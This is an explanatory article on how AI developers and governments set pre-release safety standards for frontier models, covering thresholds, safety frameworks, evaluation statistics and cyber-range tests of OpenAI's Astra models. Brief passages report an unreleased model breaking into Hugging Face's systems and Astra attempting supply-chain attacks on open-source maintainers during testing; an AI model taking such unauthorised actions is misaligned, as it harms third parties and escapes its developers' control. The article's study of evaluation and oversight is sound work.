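# How AI developers and governments can agree safety standards before a frontier model is released

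## What labs and governments must settle before a release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A model that can write software and explain chemistry can also help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon. Since 2023, developers and governments have therefore used company policies, public pledges, testing agreements and statutes to try to agree on what must happen before such a model is released. Release here means making a model available outside the developer, whether to selected users or to everyone.

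### From training to release

A developer first trains the model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through many thousands of chips. This process adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. Training the most capable systems takes months and ties up a large fraction of a company's computing power, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). The weights are stored in files, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

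Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Testers give it tasks to find out what it can do, and they attack it to see whether the refusals hold, which is known as red-teaming. Meanwhile, the company's staff may already be using the model to write code or run experiments, since internal deployment often begins well before release. The company can also release the model in steps through staged access, giving it first to a small group of vetted partners and then to wider groups.

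Nobody knows at the start of a training run exactly what the finished model will be able to do. Belfield notes that developers often discover an ability only after training, or even after deployment. Anthropic compared the situation to a car industry in which each new model had some chance of developing a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. Labs and governments that want to agree standards in advance therefore have to write rules for test results that none of them has seen. If they wait for the results, they will be negotiating after a launch date has been set.

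Labs and governments also have to settle safety standards before a release because a release is hard to undo. Withdrawing an open-weight model is practically impossible, since anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can cut off access, but it cannot recall an attack tool that a user has already written with the model or a list of software flaws that a user has already saved. Withdrawal also becomes more disruptive each week, as customers build more products that would stop working without the model.

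### Six points, and one imagined model

An advance agreement has to fix six points:

1. which models it covers;
2. what testers measure, and on which version of the model;
3. what result triggers action;
4. what the developer must then show;
5. who decides;
6. by when.

Suppose a company finishes a model that can break into a typical corporate network unaided in half of its attempts. The company has signed a pledge with its government that requires only that it test dangerous models before release.

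A company may begin by denying that its pledge applies to a model. Many laws cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computation. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) puts this threshold at 10²⁵ operations in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California and New York. A hacking model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be covered in the European Union but not in either state. Definitions that compare a model with other models also cause trouble. The first signatories of the White House commitments, in July 2023, promised to test models more powerful overall than any then on the market. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) records that the White House changed this for the companies that signed in September, who promised to test models more powerful than their own best. A model that leads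 the world in hacking but trails its rivals in everything else would escape the July wording, though it might well fall under the September wording.

A company and a government may both test a model, report honestly and still disagree because they tested different versions. The company tests the version it means to sell, which refuses most requests to attack a network. The government tests a version without safeguards (refusals, misuse monitoring and other measures that reduce harm from a capable model), and that version breaks into the network. The company's test shows how well its refusals worked that day, while the government's shows what a thief who stole the weights could do. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, used the stricter standard. Under the definition in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023),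 a model counted as a serious security risk even if users received it with technical safeguards.

The model's 50% success rate at breaking in has no consequences until someone sets a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which extra requirements begin. The company can point out that skilled human intruders do better, and officials can reply that last year's model never got in. If they pick the threshold after seeing the score, the company will want it above 50% and officials will want it below.

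Even if the developer and the government agree that a model is over the threshold, the pledge has no release condition, meaning a statement of what the developer must show or put in place before release. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sketched what such a condition could look like for biological weapons in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). The developer would have to ensure that no user, inside or outside the company, could get the model to help with a weapon, and that no thief could steal the weights. If it couldn't prevent misuse, it would have to keep the model out of use even internally. If it couldn't prevent theft, it would secure the weights as best it could and build no more models of that kind until its security improved. Hacking is a harder case because the people who defend networks want the same skill to find and patch their own flaws.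 A flat ban on help would shut them out, so the condition has to specify who gets which abilities.

A pledge that doesn't say who decides whether a model is safe to release leaves that decision with the company, which holds the weights and can launch when it likes. On the day of the first White House commitments, the Associated Press reported that some of them called for outside oversight but didn't detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable (PBS News, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*, 2023). Naming a decision-maker does not solve the whole problem. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard for dangerous hacking ability and decides whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no qualified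 outsider in a position to catch mistakes.

Finally, an agreement needs a review window, the time a government or outside tester has with a model before a given stage of release. Without one, a company could keep its promise to share the model by handing it over on Monday for a Thursday launch, and the testers would learn little. The parties must agree on when the window starts, which stage of release it applies to, and what happens if it closes before the government has answered. If the launch can then go ahead, an overworked agency loses its say, but if the launch must wait, the agency can block a product by doing nothing.

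### Who takes part

Developers have most of the advantages in these negotiations because they hold the model's weights, run most of the tests and choose the launch date.

In the United States their main counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tests models by agreement with the companies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, of May 2026, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that its testers can see the models' underlying abilities. CAISI's independence has come into doubt. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* reported that officials there had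 recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Executive Order 14409 gave the director of the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, the job of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", those whose hacking ability passes a level set by a classified test. Britain's counterpart to CAISI is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute.

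The European Union has a regulator backed by law, the EU AI Office. Sexton explains that European officials can adjust the compute threshold and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk based on its abilities. California and New York have passed laws that protect whistleblowers and require developers to report incidents and publish risk assessments. Sexton wrote in May 2026 that the US federal government did not regulate the development of frontier models.

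Outside evaluators such as METR work with both companies and governments. They have expertise and some independence from the developer, but they can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives them access.

### How the idea arose

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023) reproduces the full text of the eight promises. The first was to carry out internal and external red-teaming for every major public release within scope, with attention to biological and chemical weapons, hacking and a model's capacity to copy itself. Others covered sharing information about risks and protecting unreleased weights. The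 companies settled the first of the six points and part of the second. They set no threshold, specified no consequence for a bad result and gave nobody the power to delay a launch.

Wang and colleagues later checked how far the sixteen signatories had kept their promises. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company using its public documents up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have sound reasons not to publish how it protects them. The scores are better evidence of how little an outsider could check than of what the companies did, since the White House had set up no way to monitor the promises.

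Two months after the White House announcement came the first safety framework, a developer's published policy on thresholds, tests and safeguards. The idea had started at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team became METR. In its version a framework has five parts:

- limits, the test results that would make it unsafe to go on;
- protections, the safeguards the developer needs at its current level;
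- evaluation, the procedures for catching warning signs early;
- response, what the developer does if abilities outrun protections, up to a pause in development;
- accountability, the means by which others can check that it keeps to the policy.

Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes a set of AI Safety Levels modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. At level 2, where Anthropic then placed its own models, a system shows early signs of dangerous abilities that are not yet of practical use. A level 3 system substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or can act on its own to a limited degree. Anthropic left level 4 undefined because it considered that level too far off. The company promised to pause training or delay deployment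 whenever its models outpaced the safety measures for their level. This was an advance on the July commitments because test results now had a consequence. But Anthropic still judged its own results, and METR wrote at the time that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

Governments discussed who should judge the safety of frontier models at the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. "We shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework," Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said of the developers, as Rappler reported. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement from the summit, names ten countries, the European Union and a group of leading developers. It records that governments recognised an increasing role in seeing that frontier models undergo external evaluation before and after deployment. China had joined the summit's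 general declaration the day before but is not named in the testing statement. The statement was not binding, but its main promise was partly kept. Britain launched its AI safety institute at the summit, and its American counterpart has tested unreleased models from companies that agreed to it.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". A company could use a capability threshold or a risk threshold, which is a stated level of expected or probable harm, provided that someone could assess whether a model had crossed it. Companies would define the thresholds "with input from trusted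 actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate". The words "as appropriate" left each company free to decide how much to involve its government. If the companies could not keep the risk below the threshold, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The following day, 27 countries and the European Union promised to develop proposals for shared risk thresholds before the next summit, in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. That summit ended in February 2025 without agreed thresholds.

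The companies did somewhat better, though many were late. They had promised to publish their frameworks by the French summit. That month the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most had not met every part of the pledge. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) names Mistral AI, Meta and xAI among them. By December 2025 the number of signatories had grown to twenty, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks. Nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds and nine contained conditions for halting deployment, but only eight had both, so by that count fewer than half of the signatories had published both. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, covers the other eight signatories. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI,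 the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

### Who writes the standard and who enforces it

News reports often use the word "standard" for three different arrangements. In one, a developer sets the standard alone, as Anthropic did in 2023 with protocols it said it was "unilaterally adopting". The developer can also revise the standard alone, and if it breaks its promise, the main consequence is damage to its reputation.

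A developer can also agree a standard with a government, so that both have a say in the terms and either can ask to reopen them. OpenAI and Anthropic made testing agreements with the American government in 2024, and the next administration renegotiated them to fit its own AI plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Under the Seoul commitments, each company wrote its own thresholds, so they differ from this kind of agreement even though two governments announced them.

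A government can also impose a standard by law. The strictest form is licensing, which forbids release without the government's permission. Most of the laws now in force require much less. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but the developer chooses the thresholds, so the state enforces a standard that the company wrote. Under Executive Order 14409, the government alone sets the threshold, but developers may decline to take part.

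A voluntary standard can also last longer than an imposed one. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report certain information, but his successor rescinded it. Wang and colleagues point out that the voluntary commitments of July 2023 were never undone.

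## Thresholds that trigger extra requirements

Lawmakers and companies use three kinds of threshold to trigger extra requirements, based on compute, capability and risk. Each calls for a different measurement.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, counted in operations (single steps of arithmetic). A developer can work out the total before training begins. If it runs 20,000 chips for 100 days and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run will use about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. A regulator can therefore know months ahead which models a rule will cover.

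A capability threshold might be that a model can break into a certain kind of network in half of its attempts. Capability is a much better indicator of danger than compute is, but nobody can measure it until there is a model to test, and the score depends on how the testers run the test.

A hypothetical risk threshold might be a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model contributes to an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Risk thresholds are the only type that refers directly to the harm everyone wants to prevent, but they are also the hardest to check, because the risk depends on attackers, defenders and safeguards as well as on the model.

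### Compute thresholds and the models of 2026

Training compute is a rough guide to a model's abilities, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to train more efficiently. Toh and Jain (2026) conclude in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that compute should set "a floor, not a ceiling". This means a large training run should be enough to bring a model under scrutiny, but a model should not be exempt just because its training run was small.

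Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, adds that public estimates of the models' training compute have typically been too high.

California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, so a rule based on that number alone would miss some of the world's most capable models. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ is more likely to catch them, although some may fall below it too. The problem grows as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed to reach a given ability halved each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in 2030, which is below even the European threshold. Lawmakers could lower their thresholds,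 but the rules would then cover many weaker models from smaller companies.

If outsiders regularly overestimate a model's compute, as Kaplan's remark suggests, a regulator enforcing the threshold cannot tell from public information whether the model exceeds it and has to rely on the developer's own count.

OpenAI has a separate document for each approach. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with California's law and the European code of practice, both of which belong to regimes that start with a compute threshold. Its older safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, starts with what a model can do.

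In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed basing limits partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Researchers often convert it to perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each developer would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

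A loss threshold would catch some models that a compute threshold misses, because a better pretraining method lowers the loss even when compute stays the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who wasn't sure perplexity was exactly the right metric but thought it much better than compute alone for this reason.

But loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A developer near its loss limit would have good reason to put more effort into that second stage, which, as Lorica notes, has alignment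 problems of its own. Governments could use loss as a warning before a model is finished, but they would still have to test for the abilities they fear.

### Whether risk should decide a release

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued that developers should use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. They reasoned that nobody can yet estimate risk reliably enough to base release decisions directly on those estimates.

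A small calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose that a government and a developer will accept at most one extra chance in 1,000 per year of a successful biological attack. For small probabilities, the extra risk from a model is roughly

N × (p₁ − p₀),

where N is the number of groups that try each year, p₀ is each group's chance of success without the model and p₁ its chance with the model. If ten groups try, the model may add at most one in 10,000 to each group's chance. If a hundred try, it may add only one in 100,000. Intelligence agencies may not know N to within a factor of ten, and no experiment can measure probabilities that small.

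Testers can measure a substitute for the real-world risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a trial in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps. Developers and governments still have to guess what difference corresponds to the risk they will accept. But they can debate that guess openly and make it once, in advance, which is much better than making it in the week of a launch.

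This is a good case for using capability thresholds as triggers, but developers have mostly skipped the first step. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI examined the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave each company a percentage score on each criterion, with quotations and reasons. They weighted the criteria and combined them under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

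Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many of their thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Without a stated tolerance, an outsider cannot tell whether a capability threshold is set at the right level or whether a company has quietly moved it.

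The overall scores need careful interpretation. SaferAI based its criteria on a framework that one of its researchers helped to write, and it held a very young field to the standards of industries with decades of practice. The researchers scored written commitments, so a company could behave better or worse than its score suggests. They also acknowledge that scoring involved judgement. Their most useful comparison is between the companies themselves, which avoids part of this problem. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, three times the median. Even so, it would have scored only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting thresholds.

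The argument of Koessler and her co-authors also has a problem once a model crosses a capability threshold. OpenAI may release such a model, under its own rule, once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), in tests of whether the model Astra could be talked out of refusing hacking requests, it refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether 91.5% is enough depends on what OpenAI's other safeguards would catch, how often an attacker can try again and how much damage one success would do. These factors affect the level of risk, which a capability threshold doesn't measure. A company without a risk threshold still judges whether its safeguards are enough when it releases a model, but outsiders have no standard to compare that judgement with.

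### Biological-weapon thresholds

The three leading American developers all have thresholds for models that could help with biological weapons, but each describes the danger differently. The table paraphrases wording METR collected in December 2025. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons in the same thresholds, while OpenAI's cover biological and chemical threats.

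| Framework | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Significant help for people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, in making or obtaining a weapon and using it | A substantial boost to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Meaningful help for a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021, in creating a known threat | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the production of a threat with no human involved |
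| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Help for attackers with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | — |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower thresholds are similar, since both concern a person with some scientific training and no experience of weapons. Their higher thresholds differ more. A model that greatly sped up a state's existing weapons work, without inventing anything, could cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. A model that ran laboratory equipment by itself to make a known agent would cross OpenAI's, but Anthropic would still have to judge how much this helped a state that already employed experts. The two companies could therefore agree on a model's test results and disagree about whether it belonged in the top category.

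Google DeepMind calls the level a capability threshold, but it is also partly a risk threshold, because anyone applying it has to estimate expected harm, which depends on how many attackers there are and what they would do. The company specifies a world without generative AI as the baseline, but it still has wide discretion over what counts as "severe".

OpenAI's comparison with 2021 lets testers detect increases in risk that build up gradually across models. If they compared each new model with whatever was already on the market, each might add too little to cross the threshold, even though the total help available to a novice had grown enormously. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could let the whole industry lower its standards together.

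Words such as "meaningful", "significantly" and "substantially" matter most when a trial gives a middling result. Suppose 10% of novices complete a laboratory exercise without the model and 20% do so with it. The model has doubled the success rate, but four in five novices who use it still fail. A company could honestly argue either that this increase is meaningful or that it isn't. If it had agreed beforehand to count only increases of at least, say, fifteen percentage points, this result would not qualify.

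Some companies prefer to keep this flexibility. In its framework, Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds by arguing that the science is young and that models differ. METR found that xAI and Magic relied more than most companies on numerical benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. A benchmark score is easy to check, but it can quickly stop being useful, as OpenAI found when it tested Astra's hacking ability.

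### Hacking thresholds and the Astra rating

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. For hacking, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- with no human involved, it can find previously unknown flaws and build working attacks on them, at every level of severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems";
- given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy from start to finish against hardened targets.

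A hardened system is one whose owners have closed the usual ways of breaking in. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also included hacking among the dangers in the versions that METR compared. Google DeepMind's general method is to trace the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and set each threshold at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm. G42, an Emirati company, words its threshold far more loosely. It applies when a model's abilities "could facilitate cybersecurity threats", which is arguably true of any model that writes good code.

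*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, described the framework's Critical level as "extremely high" and its High level as vague. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first OpenAI model to do so.

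*Path to Astra* explains the company's reasons. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model has to turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, a browser component that runs the code in web pages. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws. Human experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

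This is strong evidence of ability, but it does not clearly meet the first condition. That condition refers to "many" critical systems, and the experts' tests that OpenAI described involved one browser and one operating system. OpenAI also summarized the threshold in slightly softer terms than the original, writing "without a person guiding each step" instead of "without human intervention".

Results from an outside test were more mixed. The security company Irregular tested Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges built on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it solved 63% of the Easy challenges (up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol), 30% of the Medium ones (up from 15%) and 39% of the Hard ones (up from 17%). Neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*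 adds that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but cautions against mixing these results with OpenAI's internal ones. Astra also did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so a threshold tied to such labels might not track how hard the challenges are for a model.

OpenAI and Irregular probably did not mean the same thing by "hardened". A company that wanted to avoid the Critical rating could have cited Irregular's result, pointed to the word "many" and kept Astra at High. OpenAI read its own wording cautiously, which caused some delay, but the wording did not require it to. A government cannot count on the next company, or the same company under more pressure, to be as cautious.

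At the High threshold, OpenAI requires strong safeguards before release and appropriate security during development. At the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. OpenAI says these safeguards must cover both misuse by people and unauthorised harmful actions by the model itself. Such actions are a danger even when the model is used only inside the company.

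The rating therefore affected work on Astra well before its release. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal uses of the model that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including in training and testing. But a Critical rating does not forbid release. In September, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough and decided to release Astra, with tighter limits on the most advanced hacking abilities.

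These thresholds may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI said on 18 August it was rewriting the framework. The title refers to an earlier incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer that revises its thresholds just as its models reach them may be correcting real faults, since Astra had exposed several, but it may also be making the requirements easier to meet. Stelling and colleagues found earlier cases in which companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and noted that outsiders cannot easily tell a correction from a weakening unless the company publishes each change with its reasons.

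### The British test of two Astra models

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute independently checked OpenAI's September rating of GPT-6 Astra. It tested that model and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks.

In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulated a small, weakly defended company network. UK AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network with an expert-reviewed security design. In earlier ranges, the builders had planted a weak path for the model to find, but they left no deliberate way into Zero Energy. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National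 Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

Both models got in every time they completed a run, without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
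| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

One GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results are mainly evidence for the second of OpenAI's two conditions, that a model can attack a hardened target from start to finish when given only a broad goal. They are weaker evidence for the first condition, which concerns many real systems, because Zero Energy was a single simulated network.

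The test was also easier than a real attack in some respects. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The testers had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not reflect performance in public use (UK AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The setup error weakens the result somewhat, but the absence of safeguards does not, because OpenAI's threshold concerns ability, and safeguards are considered later, in the decision about release.

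Zero Energy also shows how quickly a threshold based on one test can go out of date. Two successive models now have perfect scores on it, so it can no longer show whether a third is more capable. The success rates also don't reflect that GPT-6.2 Astra needed about 60% less time and money than the other model. Cheaper attacks are more dangerous because more people can afford them. An agreement that used only the success rate would treat a model that needed $40,000 per break-in the same as one that needed $50.

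### How many runs, how much effort and who bears the doubt

A perfect test score is easy to interpret, but intermediate scores are harder. Even if developers and governments agree on a threshold and run the test honestly, an intermediate score may leave them unsure whether the model has crossed it.

Suppose that a developer and a government have agreed that extra requirements begin when a model breaks into a certain network in 50% of attempts. The testers run it ten times and it succeeds three times. The developer says that 30% is clearly below 50%. But a model with a true success rate of 50% would succeed three times or fewer in ten attempts with a probability of

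(1 + 10 + 45 + 120) / 1,024 ≈ 17%,

which is about as likely as rolling a six with one die. The numbers in brackets count the ways of getting no successes, one, two and three, out of 1,024 equally likely sequences.

Statisticians express this doubt with a confidence interval, a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is the success rate at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of three or more successes, and the upper end is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of three or fewer. For three successes in ten attempts, the interval is about 7% to 65%. The model's true rate could be far below the threshold or well above it, and the test doesn't show which.

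With 30 successes in 100 runs, the observed rate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 21% to 40%. The whole interval is now below 50%, so the developer has made its case. In general, ten runs are conclusive only if the model succeeds at most once or at least nine times, while a hundred runs are conclusive unless it succeeds 40 to 60 times.

*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an article on the news site Yellow, reports that an early version of Claude Mythos completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10. A 50% threshold falls between these scores, but if both versions had a true success rate of 50%, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 26% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for 6 in 10 is about 26% to 88%, so the newer version's true success rate could be above or below the threshold.

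More runs don't help if the testers' limits stop the model from doing as well as it could. In those tests UK AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still improving at that limit, so a higher one would probably have raised the scores. A time limit could also have lowered the score in the Zero Energy test, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs but took a median of 42.6 hours. If the testers had stopped every run after 24 hours, at most 5 of the 11 could have succeeded, which would have put the model below a 50% threshold.

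Testers can draw out more of a model's ability by giving it more time and tokens, providing better tools, letting several copies work together or training it further on similar tasks. A developer that wants a low score can do less of all this without falsifying anything. The agreement therefore has to specify a minimum effort, and the best guide is what a determined attacker could afford. If criminals would spend $10,000 on breaking into a company, the government learns little about what they could do with the model from a test that stops at $100.

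The parties also need to choose enough different targets. A hundred runs on one network give a precise success rate for that network but reveal little about others, which may have different software and weaknesses. A statistical interval calculated from those runs does not include the uncertainty about other networks. For a threshold that refers to many systems, such as OpenAI's, ten runs on each of ten networks would be more useful than a hundred on one.

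Some results will be inconclusive however well developers and governments design the test, so their agreement must state whether the extra requirements apply in those cases. One rule would apply them only if the test shows that the success rate is above 50%. A model that succeeded in 3 of 10 runs would then be exempt. A second rule would apply them unless the test shows that the rate is below 50%. The same model would then be subject to them, because 3 successes in 10 runs do not rule out a true rate of 50% or more. OpenAI followed something close to the second rule in August 2026, when it voluntarily tightened security around Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level. Further evidence three and a half weeks later showed that the caution was justified.

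The choice also affects how much testing developers do. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, a hundred runs on Zero Energy would come to about $17,000, a trivial sum for a frontier developer. If an unclear result triggers the extra requirements, the developer has a good reason to pay for those runs, because only a clear result would avoid the requirements. If an unclear result doesn't trigger them, the developer does better to stop at ten runs.

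## Conditions a model must meet to be released

Most safety frameworks define capability thresholds much more clearly than they define what a developer must show before releasing a model that crosses one. OpenAI rated Astra Critical by comparing its test results with a fairly detailed description of hacking ability. It later released the model because it judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard that has no test for whether it has been met.

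Stelling and colleagues use two terms from risk management to distinguish the trigger from the condition. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for danger, such as how often a model breaks into a test network. A key control indicator is a measurable proxy for the strength of the protections. The developer sets a rule that once the risk indicator reaches a certain level, the control indicator must reach a set level too, and explains why this would keep the remaining risk tolerable. For the imagined hacking model, the rule might be that once the model without protections gets into the network in half of its attempts, hired attackers given 500 hours must fail to get the same help from the version on sale.

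Few companies had written rules like this by 2025. In the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, companies tended to promise to develop protections rather than specify them in advance. The median score for this part of the frameworks was 21%.

A release condition should also specify what happens by default if a developer can't meet it. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause in that case. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that version 3 of Anthropic's policy abandons its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A company that stops alone may lose customers to a less careful rival, but without a default, a developer that fails the condition has to decide for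 itself what to do, probably with a launch date approaching.

### Safeguard lists and attack tests

The easiest condition to check is a list of required safeguards. A developer might have to train the model to refuse certain requests, screen prompts and responses, monitor accounts for signs of misuse, and keep the weights on machines that few employees can access. Companies know months ahead what to build, and an inspector can confirm that each safeguard exists.

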